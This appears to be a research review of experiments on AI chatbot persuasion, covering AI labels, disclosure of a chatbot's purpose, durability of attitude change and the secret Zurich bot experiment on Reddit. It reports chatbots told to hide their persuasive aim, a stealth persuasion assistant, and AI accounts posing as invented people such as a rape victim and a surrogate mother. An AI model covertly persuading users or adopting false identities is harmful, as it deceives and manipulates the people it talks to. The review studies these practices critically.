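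Participants could list their thoughts after the conversation and pick the claim that influenced them most. The researchers could then remove that claim from the conversations with a new group. If this reduced persuasion more than removing a random other claim did, the content of the chosen claim must have mattered. Asking people what persuaded them is not enough, since they may name the facts only because facts seem like a respectable reason.

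The answer would also help explain why personas have had so little effect. If people examine the facts, the elaboration likelihood model predicts that a chatbot's charm will add little. But if a long list of facts is itself a cue, it may be so strong that a friendly or authoritative manner adds little even among people who aren't thinking hard. Researchers could test this by giving a warm chatbot and a neutral one the same arguments, with three claims in some conversations and thirty in others. If warmth helped only in the short conversations, and only among people with little interest in the topic, the large number of claims in experiments so far may have hidden its effect.

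A persona can also change how many claims a chatbot makes. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models wrote shorter answers than the original models, so they may have included fewer facts. If a warm chatbot persuades people less, researchers should check how many claims it made before concluding that people resist warmth.

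## What makes people scrutinise a chatbot more or less?

Researchers have mostly tried to change how hard chatbot users think by changing what users know about the chatbot, such as whether it is an AI, what it is meant to achieve and how often it has been right. They have rarely made the topic more relevant to users or distracted them.

### Do people argue less with an AI?

*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and Jung in which people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some participants believed they were chatting with an AI and others with another participant, but a language model wrote the replies in both cases, with instructions to argue for the opposite of whatever the person first preferred. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were more easily persuaded.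 The paper gives no sample sizes or effect sizes for these experiments, so we can't tell whether the difference was large enough to matter much.

Tomaino's explanation is that people think an AI can't be persuaded, so they see little point in thinking of a good reply. In pilot studies, people rated AI as less persuadable, and many said that it can't really hold an opinion or that its position is fixed in advance.

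Someone who types fewer objections to a chatbot is not necessarily elaborating less, because counterarguing is only one kind of elaboration. A person who stops defending their morning run may be thinking less about the whole question, or may be thinking just as much but considering the case for evenings more fairly. The elaboration likelihood model predicts that if people think less when they believe they are talking to an AI, the strength of its arguments should matter less to them. If they only think less defensively, strong arguments should gain much more persuasive power than weak ones. An experiment would have to vary argument quality to find out which happens. People can also object silently, so the number of objections they type is an imperfect measure of how many they have.

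The link between arguing less and being persuaded is less certain than the effect of the label. The researchers randomly assigned what people believed about their partner, but not how much they argued, and some people may have stopped arguing because the replies were already convincing them. The replies probably also differed between the groups, because the model responded to what people wrote. With fewer objections to answer, the supposed AI may have made more claims, and the number of claims predicted persuasion well in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments.

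The Stanford business school article *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes a similar result from Tormala and Lu, who found that people were more receptive to messages opposing their views when they believed the messages came from an AI. Their explanation is different, however. They suggest that people thought an AI was better informed than a person, less biased and less intent on persuading them.

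### Why have other experiments found no effect of the AI label?

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, had GPT-4o talk to 955 people about a conspiracy theory they believed or, if they had none, another belief that most experts reject. They told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others to an "expert", and prompted GPT-4o to write in either a neutral or a more human-like style. Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points out of 100 and confidence in the other beliefs by about 5. Neither the label nor the human-like persona created by the style prompt made a detectable difference.

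Boissin and colleagues report a Bayes factor of more than 500,000 in favour of no effect, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The figure comes from comparing a model with six extra terms (for the label, the style and their combinations) to a model with none of them. If the terms contribute equally, the evidence against each one is about 9 to 1, which is still reasonably good. Only 45% of the people in the "expert" group clearly described their partner as human. Another 21% suspected an AI, but excluding them did not change the result.

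In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues tested written messages rather than conversations. They had 1,601 Americans read a GPT-4o message in favour of a policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. They told participants that an expert AI model or a human policy expert had written it, or gave no author. Support rose by an average of 9.7 points out of 100. The AI label made the message 1.0 point less persuasive than the human label (95% confidence interval from 2.9 points less to 0.8 more) and 0.1 points more persuasive than no label (from 1.7 less to 2.0 more). Older participants responded about 3 points worse to the AI label than to the human one, but this was the only clear difference among the several subgroups the researchers tested.

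The human expert label also made little difference, adding only about 1 point compared with no label. This is surprising because Gallegos and colleagues chose issues on which few people have firm views, and Kumkale and colleagues found that credibility matters most on such issues. However, Kumkale and colleagues compared credible sources with ones people had reason to doubt. The GPT-4o messages already used evidence and expert endorsements, so readers may have found them credible without any label.

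Several things could explain why Tomaino and Jung found an effect when these researchers did not.

| Experiment | What people received | What they believed about the source | Effect of believing it was an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomaino | Conversation about a matter of opinion | AI or another participant | More persuasion |
| Boissin and colleagues | Two-round conversation about a doubtful belief | AI or "expert" | No detectable difference |
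| Gallegos and colleagues | One written message about a policy | Expert AI, human expert or no information | No detectable difference |

I think the third column matters most.

In Tomaino and Jung's experiments, the alternative to an AI was another participant, whose opinion about evening exercise is worth no more than one's own. In the other two studies, the alternative was usually an expert. People may see as little point in arguing with an expert as with an AI, though for a different reason.

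People also had fewer chances to argue, because they could not reply to a written message and had only two rounds of conversation in Boissin and colleagues' study. Participants in that study who believed they were talking to an AI used a slightly narrower vocabulary, but did not differ significantly in their use of words that connect arguments. Those words are a crude measure of arguing, because a person can object without using them.

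The topic may matter too. A preference for morning exercise depends largely on taste, whereas a conspiracy theory includes claims that evidence can contradict. If the evidence causes most of the change in belief, as *Just the facts* suggests, a label would have little effect.

Some researchers have found that an AI label makes a message less persuasive. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, conclude that chatbots reduce these beliefs "not because of but despite being perceived as AI". *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, lists experiments in which people preferred vaccine messages from human authorities or judged arguments less persuasive when they were labelled as AI. But those experiments measured people's ratings, not how far their views moved. In another experiment in the survey, people rated an AI source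 as less competent but thought its advice was just as good.

### What happens when people learn the chatbot's purpose?

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared an AI label with a fuller disclosure. In July 2026, 1,500 UK adults each talked to a GPT-5.6 chatbot about one of 60 policy issues for two to six turns. The chatbot was instructed to persuade people with facts and evidence and not to reveal this goal. It had no information about which version each person had seen, so it could not adapt to the disclosure.

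One group saw no disclosure. Another saw a card labelled "AI-generated" before the chat and a banner throughout. The last group saw the same label, but their card also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the side it would argue for, its method and the order to conceal its goal.

| Disclosure | Shift towards the chatbot's side (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
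| AI label, purpose and instructions | 6.3 points |

The label alone made almost no difference. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimated its effect at 0.06 points (90% confidence interval −2.0 to 2.1) after adjusting for the issue and other factors in their model. The fuller disclosure reduced the shift by 6.8 points compared with the label alone, and the estimated effect was in the same direction for all 60 issues.

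People noticed the label, since 98% of those in the label group remembered it. But they already knew they were talking to an AI chatbot. In every group, including the one without a label, 98% to 99% said they had talked to one.

The fuller disclosure increased persuasion knowledge, an idea Friestad and Wright introduced in 1994 to describe a person's awareness that someone is trying to persuade them and how they are doing it. For example, a customer who recognises a shop assistant's compliment as a sales technique may stop treating it as a sincere opinion. Yazan and colleagues suggested persuasion knowledge as one reason their friendly assistant backfired. People can be told that a chatbot is an AI without learning that it is trying to change their minds.

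The next table compares the group that saw the full disclosure with the group that saw only the label.

| Outcome | Effect of disclosing purpose and instructions |
|---|---|
| Persuasion knowledge (7-point scale) | 0.71 higher |
| Feeling that the conversation was manipulative (7-point scale) | 0.62 higher |
| Counterarguing | 0.49 higher |
| Warmth towards the chatbot (0–100) | 5.0 lower |
| Anger | No significant difference |

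### Did the disclosure make people think harder?

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that counterarguing rose and persuasion fell, but they do not claim that people resisted because they argued more. They measured counterarguing after people had reported their final attitudes, so someone who noticed that their opinion had barely changed may have inferred that they must have been arguing with the chatbot. In that case, their resistance led them to report counterarguing.

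Measuring counterarguing earlier would help but would not be enough. Random assignment shows that the disclosure affected both outcomes, but not that one caused the other, because something else, such as lower trust, could have caused both. A stronger test would add a distracting task for half of each group. If counterarguing is what protects people, distraction should make the disclosure less effective.

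The disclosure may also have reduced persuasion without making anyone think harder. People who learn that a chatbot was instructed to argue for one side know that it has selected its facts, and selected facts are weaker evidence than a balanced account. They could reasonably change their beliefs half as much even if they gave the arguments no extra thought.

If people did think harder, the elaboration likelihood model allows for two explanations of why they were persuaded less. Their thinking may have been biased towards finding objections, or it may have been fair and exposed weak arguments. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used one persuasive prompt and did not vary argument quality, so their experiment can't distinguish between the two. People who saw the full disclosure were at least not ignoring the chatbot, since they wrote slightly more messages after the two compulsory rounds (3.4, compared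 with 3.0 in the group without a disclosure) and spent longer in the conversation.

The result seems to conflict with *Just the facts*, in which GPT-4 still reduced belief in conspiracy theories when people knew it was trying to change their minds. *Just the facts* reports at least a 97% probability that GPT-4 kept half or more of its usual effect in this condition. The data are consistent with a moderate loss, but barely consistent with one as large as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found.

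Learning that the chatbot had been told to hide its goal may explain the difference. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr presented the chat to everyone as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy, so even people who saw no disclosure had a strong hint about its purpose. Those who saw the full disclosure also learned that the chatbot had been told to hide that purpose, which is a good reason to distrust it. Because the researchers tested the disclosure as a whole, they can't tell how much each part contributed. An easy next step would be to tell some people the purpose without mentioning the order to conceal it.

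The disclosure also made people find the campaign's methods less acceptable and support stronger penalties against it. DiGiuseppe and Robison found a broader reaction in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, where they warned people that ChatGPT was biased against their party. The strong warning made people less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions, by 0.20 standard deviations, and slightly reduced their trust in AI chatbots generally. A warning about one conversation can therefore make people avoid later ones, including some that might have corrected a mistake.

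### What does Article 50 require?

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026, two days after Rauchfleisch and Jungherr finished collecting data. It requires providers of chatbots and other systems that interact directly with people to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI. The label-only group in their experiment represents this approach.

The experiment suggests that such a label will do little to reduce persuasion when people already know they are talking to a chatbot. The duty may still be useful, because a user who has been chatting with a convincing human persona may learn something important from the label, and people have a reason to want that information whether or not it changes their opinions. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that their result does not apply to AI-generated posts in a social media feed, where readers may not know who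 wrote them.

The rule would let a company tell users that its friendly nurse is an AI without telling them that it chose the nurse persona to sell more blood pressure monitors. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest adding a disclosure of the chatbot's purpose and instructions. They take the idea from the EU's law on political advertising, Regulation 2024/900, which does not cover chatbots. It requires advertisers to identify political advertisements and name their sponsors. When advertisers use personal data to target people, they must also explain the main reasons why a person is seeing the advertisement.

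Disclosing a chatbot's purpose would rely on companies to describe their instructions honestly, which is why Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want disclosures to be binding and open to audit. People may stop noticing them once every chatbot has one. Disclosure would also weaken honest public health campaigns, perhaps as much as it would weaken dishonest ones. Restricting a chatbot to accurate claims does not depend on users being alert, and Costello and colleagues found that it greatly reduced the chatbot's ability to promote conspiracy theories.

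### Can people practise resisting?

Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, tried to prepare people for a persuasive chatbot. They built a game, LLMimic, in which the player acts as a language model in training. The player predicts the next word in a text, then imitates example answers, and finally chooses between replies to earn a reward. A control group watched an 11-minute video about the history of AI.

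The 274 American participants then each talked to one of three chatbots based on GPT-4o. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, one tried to get money by any means, and one helped them book a hotel while marking certain hotels as "Featured". The researchers counted people as persuaded if they agreed to pay or chose the target hotel.

People who had played the game had lower odds of being persuaded, with an odds ratio of 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.96, p = .045). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so if half the control group had been persuaded, an odds ratio of 0.58 would mean that 37% of the players were. It does not mean that 42% fewer people were persuaded. The confidence interval runs from a large benefit to almost none. Players were persuaded less often in all three scenarios, but each scenario averaged fewer than 50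 people per group, which is too few to show where the game helped most.

It is also unclear why the game helped. Trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups, so a loss of trust does not explain the difference. Players scored higher on a questionnaire about their understanding of AI, which may have made them more careful. But the game also included manipulative messages, had players choose persuasive text about losing weight, and showed how models use emotional appeals and personalisation. It may have worked by teaching persuasion knowledge, and the lessons about training may have added little. Testing a version of the game without the persuasion material would help separate these explanations.

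There are a few hints that players thought more. In the hotel scenario, they spent about a third longer with the chatbot than the control group did. They also rated it as more ethical, which suggests they had not simply become hostile to AI. But they tended to spend less time on each turn with the chatbot that asked for money without a cause, although this difference was not significant. This may be because someone who spots a scam has little reason to study its arguments.

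### Do people notice when a chatbot is always wrong?

Experience might also make people more careful. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this in four experiments. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about science, logic and probability. They then discussed five of them with an assistant, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The fifth conversation showed how much the assistant's record affected people's trust.

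When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the helpful assistant 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without this feedback, the unhelpful assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%, so four conversations with an assistant that was always wrong had not made them more resistant to it.

The questions were hard to judge without help. A separate group of 90 students scored 47% on average, slightly worse than guessing. Participants had little ability to evaluate the arguments, however motivated they were, so the elaboration likelihood model predicts that they would rely heavily on cues.

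Feedback seems to have given people a better cue for whether to believe the assistant, rather than a greater ability to examine its arguments. In one experiment, some participants had no conversation and saw only a statement of which answer the assistant thought was correct. A good track record did not help the conversational assistant significantly more than it helped these statements, which contained no arguments. People could apparently use the track record without considering the assistant's reasons.

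Jones and colleagues also predicted that an unreliable assistant would make people think more deeply, which should give true claims an advantage over false ones. They found this advantage only when people were already very confident in their own answers. Those people may have known enough to tell a good explanation from a bad one.

Conversations were still much more persuasive than bare statements, so something in them besides the assistant's record mattered. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success, but success may have led to the flattery, as with the compliments in Vonschallen and colleagues' experiment.

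In the last experiment, people followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time. This fits Tomaino's finding that people yield more to an AI, but the human advisers here wrote their own messages, so the AI may have argued better.

### Do people who enjoy thinking resist better?

Jones and colleagues found that people with a high need for cognition resisted persuasion best, but Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*. In their Talk2AI project, 770 Italian adults each had four weekly conversations with a chatbot about climate change, health misinformation or maths anxiety. People with a higher need for cognition reported that the conversations had changed their opinions more. So did people who were more agreeable, extraverted or trusting of language models, and trust was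 the strongest predictor.

Neither result contradicts the elaboration likelihood model, which predicts that people who enjoy thinking are easier to persuade when the arguments are strong and harder to persuade when they are weak.

The two studies roughly fit this pattern. Jones and colleagues' assistants often had to defend wrong answers, and sometimes struggled to do so coherently. The Talk2AI chatbots did not have to do this. An automatic classifier flagged logical fallacies in 14.5% of their messages, compared with 17% of the participants' messages, so most of what the chatbots wrote may have been reasonable enough to convince a careful reader. But this explanation was proposed after the results were known, and nobody rated the arguments in either study.

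The measures also differ. Jones and colleagues recorded whether people changed their answers. Carrillo and colleagues asked people how much the conversation had changed their views. They did not ask in which direction, and they had no control group. People who enjoy thinking may notice small changes in their opinions that others miss, or may like to see themselves as open to new ideas. Participants' ratings of the strength of their original arguments changed little over the four weeks. Carrillo and colleagues treat the reported opinion change more as a sense of having been influenced than as a measure of lasting change.

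The Talk2AI chatbot interface may also have affected the role of need for cognition. In the first three rounds of each conversation, it offered participants replies such as "Are you sure about what you wrote?", which encouraged all of them to question the chatbot. The need for cognition scale also had only six questions, as in Many Labs 3.

Jones and colleagues' data allow a better test of the prediction, because every question had a right answer and the researchers have released the conversations. If people with a high need for cognition resisted only wrong advice, they were probably judging the arguments. If they resisted correct advice just as much, they may have been more attached to their own answers.

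## Do the changes last, and do they occur outside experiments?

The elaboration likelihood model predicts that attitudes based on a cue will fade sooner than attitudes based on arguments. Most chatbot experiments can't test this because they measure people's opinions only once after the conversation. A few researchers have measured participants' opinions again weeks or months later, and others have studied chatbots that argue with people in everyday use.

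### What remains after weeks or months

In one of their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues asked people for their opinions again a month after they talked to GPT-4o. The effect was 36% of its original size for the first conversation and 42% for the second.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, found that the effect faded somewhat more slowly. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet argue that undocumented immigrants should pay the same reduced college fees as other residents of their state. The conversation raised support for such policies on a five-point scale by 0.363 points at first and by 0.206 points five weeks later. A three-minute video of a teacher talking about his undocumented students had almost the same effect, which faded at the same rate.

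| What changed people's attitudes | Time until follow-up | Share of the effect remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation with GPT-4o | One month | 36% to 42% |
| Conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Five weeks | 57% |
| Video of a teacher | Five weeks | 56% |
| Credible rather than non-credible source (Kumkale and colleagues) | Usually about two weeks | 60% |

An election study by Lin and colleagues, which PsyPost describes, found that about a third of the shift remained after some weeks.

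The last row of the table comes closest to a pure cue effect, since the message was the same whichever source people thought it came from. This effect persisted about as well as the effects of the conversations, although over a shorter time. The figures therefore don't clearly show that chatbot conversations produce the durable attitudes that the theory associates with careful thought, but they don't rule it out either, because the studies differed in topic, country and scale. Even the gap between the two chatbots could be due to chance, as the 57% has a margin of error of roughly 40% to 75%.

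*Durable attitude change using active processing* (2025), a University of Waterloo thesis, followed people for longer. A GPT-3.5 chatbot argued about free trade and legal kidney markets using utilitarian (based on consequences), deontological (based on duties and rights), emotional or narrative arguments. All four kinds changed attitudes at first, and most of the changes remained after a week. At seven weeks only the narrative arguments still had a detectable effect, but the average change across all the arguments persisted at eighteen weeks.

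Only stories had a statistically significant lasting effect, but this doesn't show that their effects last longer than those of the other three kinds of argument. Those may also have had lasting effects that were too small to detect separately, and the thesis found no sign that the type of argument affected persuasion overall.

### Why a lasting change does not prove careful thought

The thesis attributes its lasting effects to active thinking. Part of its evidence is that people who remembered the conversation vividly had changed their attitudes more, while remembering the argument accurately made no difference. The result for accurate memory is unsurprising, since recall also had little to do with agreement in the 1981 examination experiment. The link between vivid memory and attitude change is harder to interpret. A person might remember the conversation clearly because they thought hard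 during it, because the chatbot was entertaining, or because it had changed their mind.

An effect can also persist for reasons unrelated to how it began. Someone who accepts a policy because a nurse recommended it may later read supporting articles and then have arguments of their own. People in a follow-up survey may remember their earlier answer and repeat it. Petty and Cacioppo acknowledge that an attitude based on a cue can last if people encounter the cue often enough.

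The share remaining is also an average over different people and influences. Suppose a conversation moves people 10 points, half through its arguments and half through the chatbot's charm. If 70% of the shift from arguments and 10% of the shift from charm remain after a month, the total remaining shift is 4 points. A 10-point shift produced entirely by arguments would also leave 4 points if 40% of it remained.

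A better test would isolate the persona's effect by having a warm chatbot and a neutral one present the same arguments, then comparing how much each persuades people immediately and a month later. If warmth is only a cue, the difference between the chatbots should shrink faster than the difference between strong and weak arguments. The experiment would have to be large. In the study by Chen and colleagues, only 3,412 of 5,198 participants completed the follow-up, and the remaining effect was smaller. They would have needed more than four times as many people to measure it as reliably as the immediate effect.

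### Has any follow-up compared personas?

The same study comes closest. Claude told some participants that it was a human and others that it was an AI, and in both cases it was instructed to build rapport, admit vulnerability and acknowledge people's emotions. The claimed identity made no difference at the time (0.00 points, standard error 0.033) or five weeks later (0.018 points, standard error 0.038).

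The immediate result is fairly precise, since it rules out that claiming to be human changed the chatbot's effect by more than about a fifth. The later result is less precise, since the claim could have made the remaining effect as much as 45% larger or about a quarter smaller. Some people may also not have believed the claim, as happened when Boissin and colleagues called their chatbot an expert.

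Being human is a weak credential, so this experiment provides little evidence about whether a chatbot's claim to be a doctor or its warm manner has lasting effects. Two other studies took later measurements, but they do not fill this gap. Kim and colleagues ran their experiment with partisan chatbots in two waves but found no meaningful initial shift in participants' views on the issues. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) measured attitudes a week after people talked to a chatbot that represented the opposing party. Its main experiment compared this chatbot with one that discussed an apolitical topic and with a game, so it could not separate the effect of the chatbot's identity from that of the political conversation. No follow-up appears to have compared warm and neutral chatbots, or authoritative and submissive ones.

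### Eight weeks of quiet argument

People in these experiments knew that they were in a study and had to talk about the topic. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to ordinary use. He randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups:

- one group used a chatbot that argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, without revealing that it was trying to persuade them;
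- another used an ordinary chatbot;
- the remaining group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

| Treatment | Attitude change (standard deviations) | Change on a yes-or-no policy question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The open conversation had about ten times the effect of the stealth condition. Part of this difference may come from timing, because the single conversation came at the end and its effect had no time to fade. But if its effect faded as much as those in the follow-ups above, it would still be 0.13 to 0.21 standard deviations after a month, roughly four to six times the stealth effect.

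The estimate for stealth persuasion is also uncertain. With about 1,050 people in each group, a simple comparison would have a margin of error of roughly 0.085 standard deviations, although adjusting for people's earlier attitudes would reduce it. The true effect could be zero or perhaps as large as 0.12, which would be a third of the open conversation's effect.

The result's implications for hidden influence depend on how often the policy came up. If only one person in ten ever mentioned it, and the stealth chatbot persuaded those people as well as the open conversation did, the average effect would be 0.036 standard deviations, almost exactly what Kalla found. The same average could also arise if everybody discussed the policy and the quiet arguments hardly worked. Only the average matters for an election, but the two explanations have different implications for a theory of persuasion.

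The two explanations also suggest different dangers. If the problem is a lack of opportunity, a company could have its chatbot bring up the policy itself, though users would then be more likely to notice. This would help the company less if the problem is weak arguments. A chatbot that has to slip its case into an answer about something else probably can't include the long series of facts that made Hackenburg and colleagues' chatbots persuasive.

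People were persuaded even when a conversation's purpose was open, so being noticed was less of an obstacle than one might expect. Full disclosure of a chatbot's purpose and instructions roughly halved persuasion in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, but half of 0.36 is still about five times 0.034. Secrecy protects a persuader from suspicion, but it may also require the persuader to say very little.

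The stealth chatbot is not a test of the peripheral route, because users who didn't realise that it was trying to persuade them may still have read its answers carefully, particularly if they had asked about the policy. Kalla also did not vary the chatbot's persona, so the experiment can't show whether a more likable chatbot would have been more persuasive.

### AI accounts on ChangeMyView

In November 2024, researchers at the University of Zurich began testing AI persuasion on people who did not know they were in an experiment. They posted replies on ChangeMyView, a Reddit debate forum where a poster who finds a reply convincing can award its author a "delta". According to their write-up, *Can AI Change Your View?*, their system generated 16 draft replies to each post, used a language model to choose the best in a knockout tournament, and published the winner from an account that looked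 human.

They randomly assigned each post to one of three conditions. The human figure below is for ordinary replies to posts on the forum.

| Condition | What the AI had to work with | Replies that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | The post | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| Personalised | The post, and the poster's likely age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics | 18% | 13% to 25% |
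| Community aligned | The post, with a model trained on replies that had earned deltas | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Human baseline | | 3% | 2% to 3% |

Using personal details that another model had guessed from the poster's last 100 posts and comments made no detectable difference. Training on successful human replies seems to have made the replies less persuasive, although that condition used a single model and the others used a mixture of three.

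The comparison with humans is less reliable than the large gap suggests. The researchers replied to 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because they excluded posts that were later deleted. If all the deleted posts had counted as failures, and deletions were spread evenly, the success rates would fall to between 4% and 8%. That is still above the human rate, which would probably fall too. The AI also sent the best of 16 drafts, while the human baseline includes hasty replies. Finally, posters award a delta to publicly acknowledge a good point, which may involve only a small change of opinion.

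### Why the experiment cannot show what a claimed identity does

Some of the AI accounts used invented personal backgrounds in their arguments. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), they posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter, among others. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* adds that one account claimed to have been a surrogate mother while arguing against a ban on paid surrogacy, and that others posed as doctors, lawyers and veterans.

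These false identities are personas in the fullest sense, but the experiment can't show whether they contributed to the AI's high success rate, because the researchers randomised the models' information and training, not whether a reply claimed an identity. Comparing the deltas for replies with and without such claims wouldn't settle the question, because the replies would also differ in topic, length and argument. For example, an invented surrogate mother appears in a discussion of surrogacy, where posters may be easier or harder to persuade than they are about taxes. The published replies were also a selected group, since one with a false identity appeared only if the judging model chose it over 15 others in the tournament, perhaps for reasons unrelated to the identity.

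Even a fair comparison would not show how the identity persuaded readers. "I was a surrogate, and nobody exploited me" is evidence about surrogacy if it is true, so it could persuade a careful reader through the central route, as an invented memo could in the conspiracy experiments. A less careful reader might just feel that a surrogate must know best. To isolate the identity as a cue, researchers would need to post the same reply with and without a sentence that describes the author but adds no relevant experience. They could do this on a mock forum, with people who had agreed to take part.

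### What happened to the study

The university's ethics committee had approved the project, but Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025) found that the researchers had not followed some of its recommendations. The forum bans undisclosed AI comments, and the researchers told its moderators about the experiment only after collecting the data. The Decoder reports that they falsely told the AI in its instructions that users had given informed consent. Moderators also complained that the team had added personalisation without further ethical review.

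The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rules but argued that the subject's importance justified this, that disclosure would have made the study impossible, and that a team member had checked every comment for harm. The committee gave the lead researcher a formal warning and planned stricter reviews. However, it judged the risks to users to be minimal and declined to block publication, saying that blocking it would be out of proportion to the value of the findings.

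Others disagreed about the harm. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University, quoted by Retraction Watch, asked whether people on the forum would still trust that they were talking to each other. Ho (2025), in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*, reported that Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "improper and highly unethical". 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reported that the company was making formal legal demands. The team then decided not to publish, so its results are available only as an extended abstract, without the full analysis others would need to check them.

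### Why is the influence so hard to see?

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looked for signs that chatbots were changing votes and found almost none, which is surprising if they can out-argue champion debaters. Campaigns in the 2026 US midterm elections spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that, yet Democrats beat their polls by about four points in key races. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters got replies from 1.7% of them, and only 10% to 20% of those who replied kept the conversation going for an hour or more. Hundreds of fake accounts argued online for letting Nvidia sell chips to China, but Tadepalli doubts they persuaded anyone.

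Tadepalli's explanation is that experiments make persuasion easy, because participants have agreed to pay attention and probably don't hold their views strongly. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, similarly argues that getting people's attention and changing settled views are much harder than being persuasive. On attention, 虎嗅网's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a news feature in *Science*, reports that only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to discuss politics with an AI.

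This is good evidence that AI persuasion has reached few people so far, but much weaker evidence about how it affects the people it does reach. By Tadepalli's figures, the texting campaign had a long conversation with two or three voters in every thousand it contacted. If those conversations had raised support among these voters by 10 percentage points, overall support would have risen by about 0.03 points, which no poll could detect. The advertisements are a poor test too, since an AI-generated video can't answer a viewer's objections. And election results depend on so many other things that a party can lose ground even if its advertisements work.

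Tadepalli also points to foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT. In OpenAI's first report on them, none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they had spread. But the report covers only operations that OpenAI caught, and it dates from 2024, when models were less persuasive.

### Would more exposure change the answer?

The best reply to Tadepalli and Simon is that attention is the bottleneck now but will probably become less of one. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found chatbots about as persuasive as campaign advertisements. They estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, including the cost of getting people to talk to it, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. But they thought ordinary campaigns were much easier to scale. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le,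 2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and found that the models outperformed standard advertisements.

Campaigns are also getting better access to voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes a growing number of campaigns, including Ace Parsi's in West Virginia, that use AI agents to text people. Each agent can hold thousands of conversations a day. People may also find a chatbot easier to talk to than a political opponent. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* includes an experiment on how much more willing partisans are to talk to an AI from the other side than to a person from that side.

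*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* extends the argument to AI that influences most of what someone reads, along with the people they trust, so they can no longer avoid it. Kalla's result has little bearing on that situation, because his participants' friends and news came from outside the experiment. But the argument is a forecast, and nobody has measured persuasion under such conditions.

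### Companion chatbots

Companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance, are the most obvious way to overcome the attention problem today. Their users return by choice, sometimes for months, and often tell the chatbot things that would help it choose an argument. They may also trust it far more than they would trust a stranger in a survey. If a persona's appeal can build up over time, it should do so among these users.

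No experiment seems to have tested whether months with a companion chatbot make its opinions more persuasive. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), a research agenda for chatbots with varied personas, describes the effect of persona on manipulation as understudied. The nearest evidence is thin and comes from much shorter interactions. Sasaki and Inaba found that a friendly five-turn chat made people more likely to follow an agent that changed its mind. In the four-week Talk2AI project, people who trusted language models more reported larger changes of opinion, but trust was not randomly assigned. Kalla's participants used a chatbot for two months, but as a general assistant rather than a companion.

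A companion's persona might affect users' views even if it makes no argument more convincing. In the earlier example, one user in ten raises a policy, and a conversation about it moves their views by 0.36 standard deviations. If a warmer persona led users to talk more, so that 15% raised the policy, the average shift across all users would rise from 0.036 to 0.054 standard deviations. Laboratory experiments can't detect this because they assign everyone a conversation. The elaboration likelihood model doesn't cover it either, since it describes how people respond to a message they have already received.

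Researchers could separate the two effects by giving people a warm or a neutral companion for several weeks and recording how often they used it and what they discussed. In a final conversation, both companions would openly argue for a policy using the same arguments. If the warm companion persuaded people more in that conversation, the relationship would have made its arguments more effective. If people only talked to it more often, its influence would come from extra exposure.
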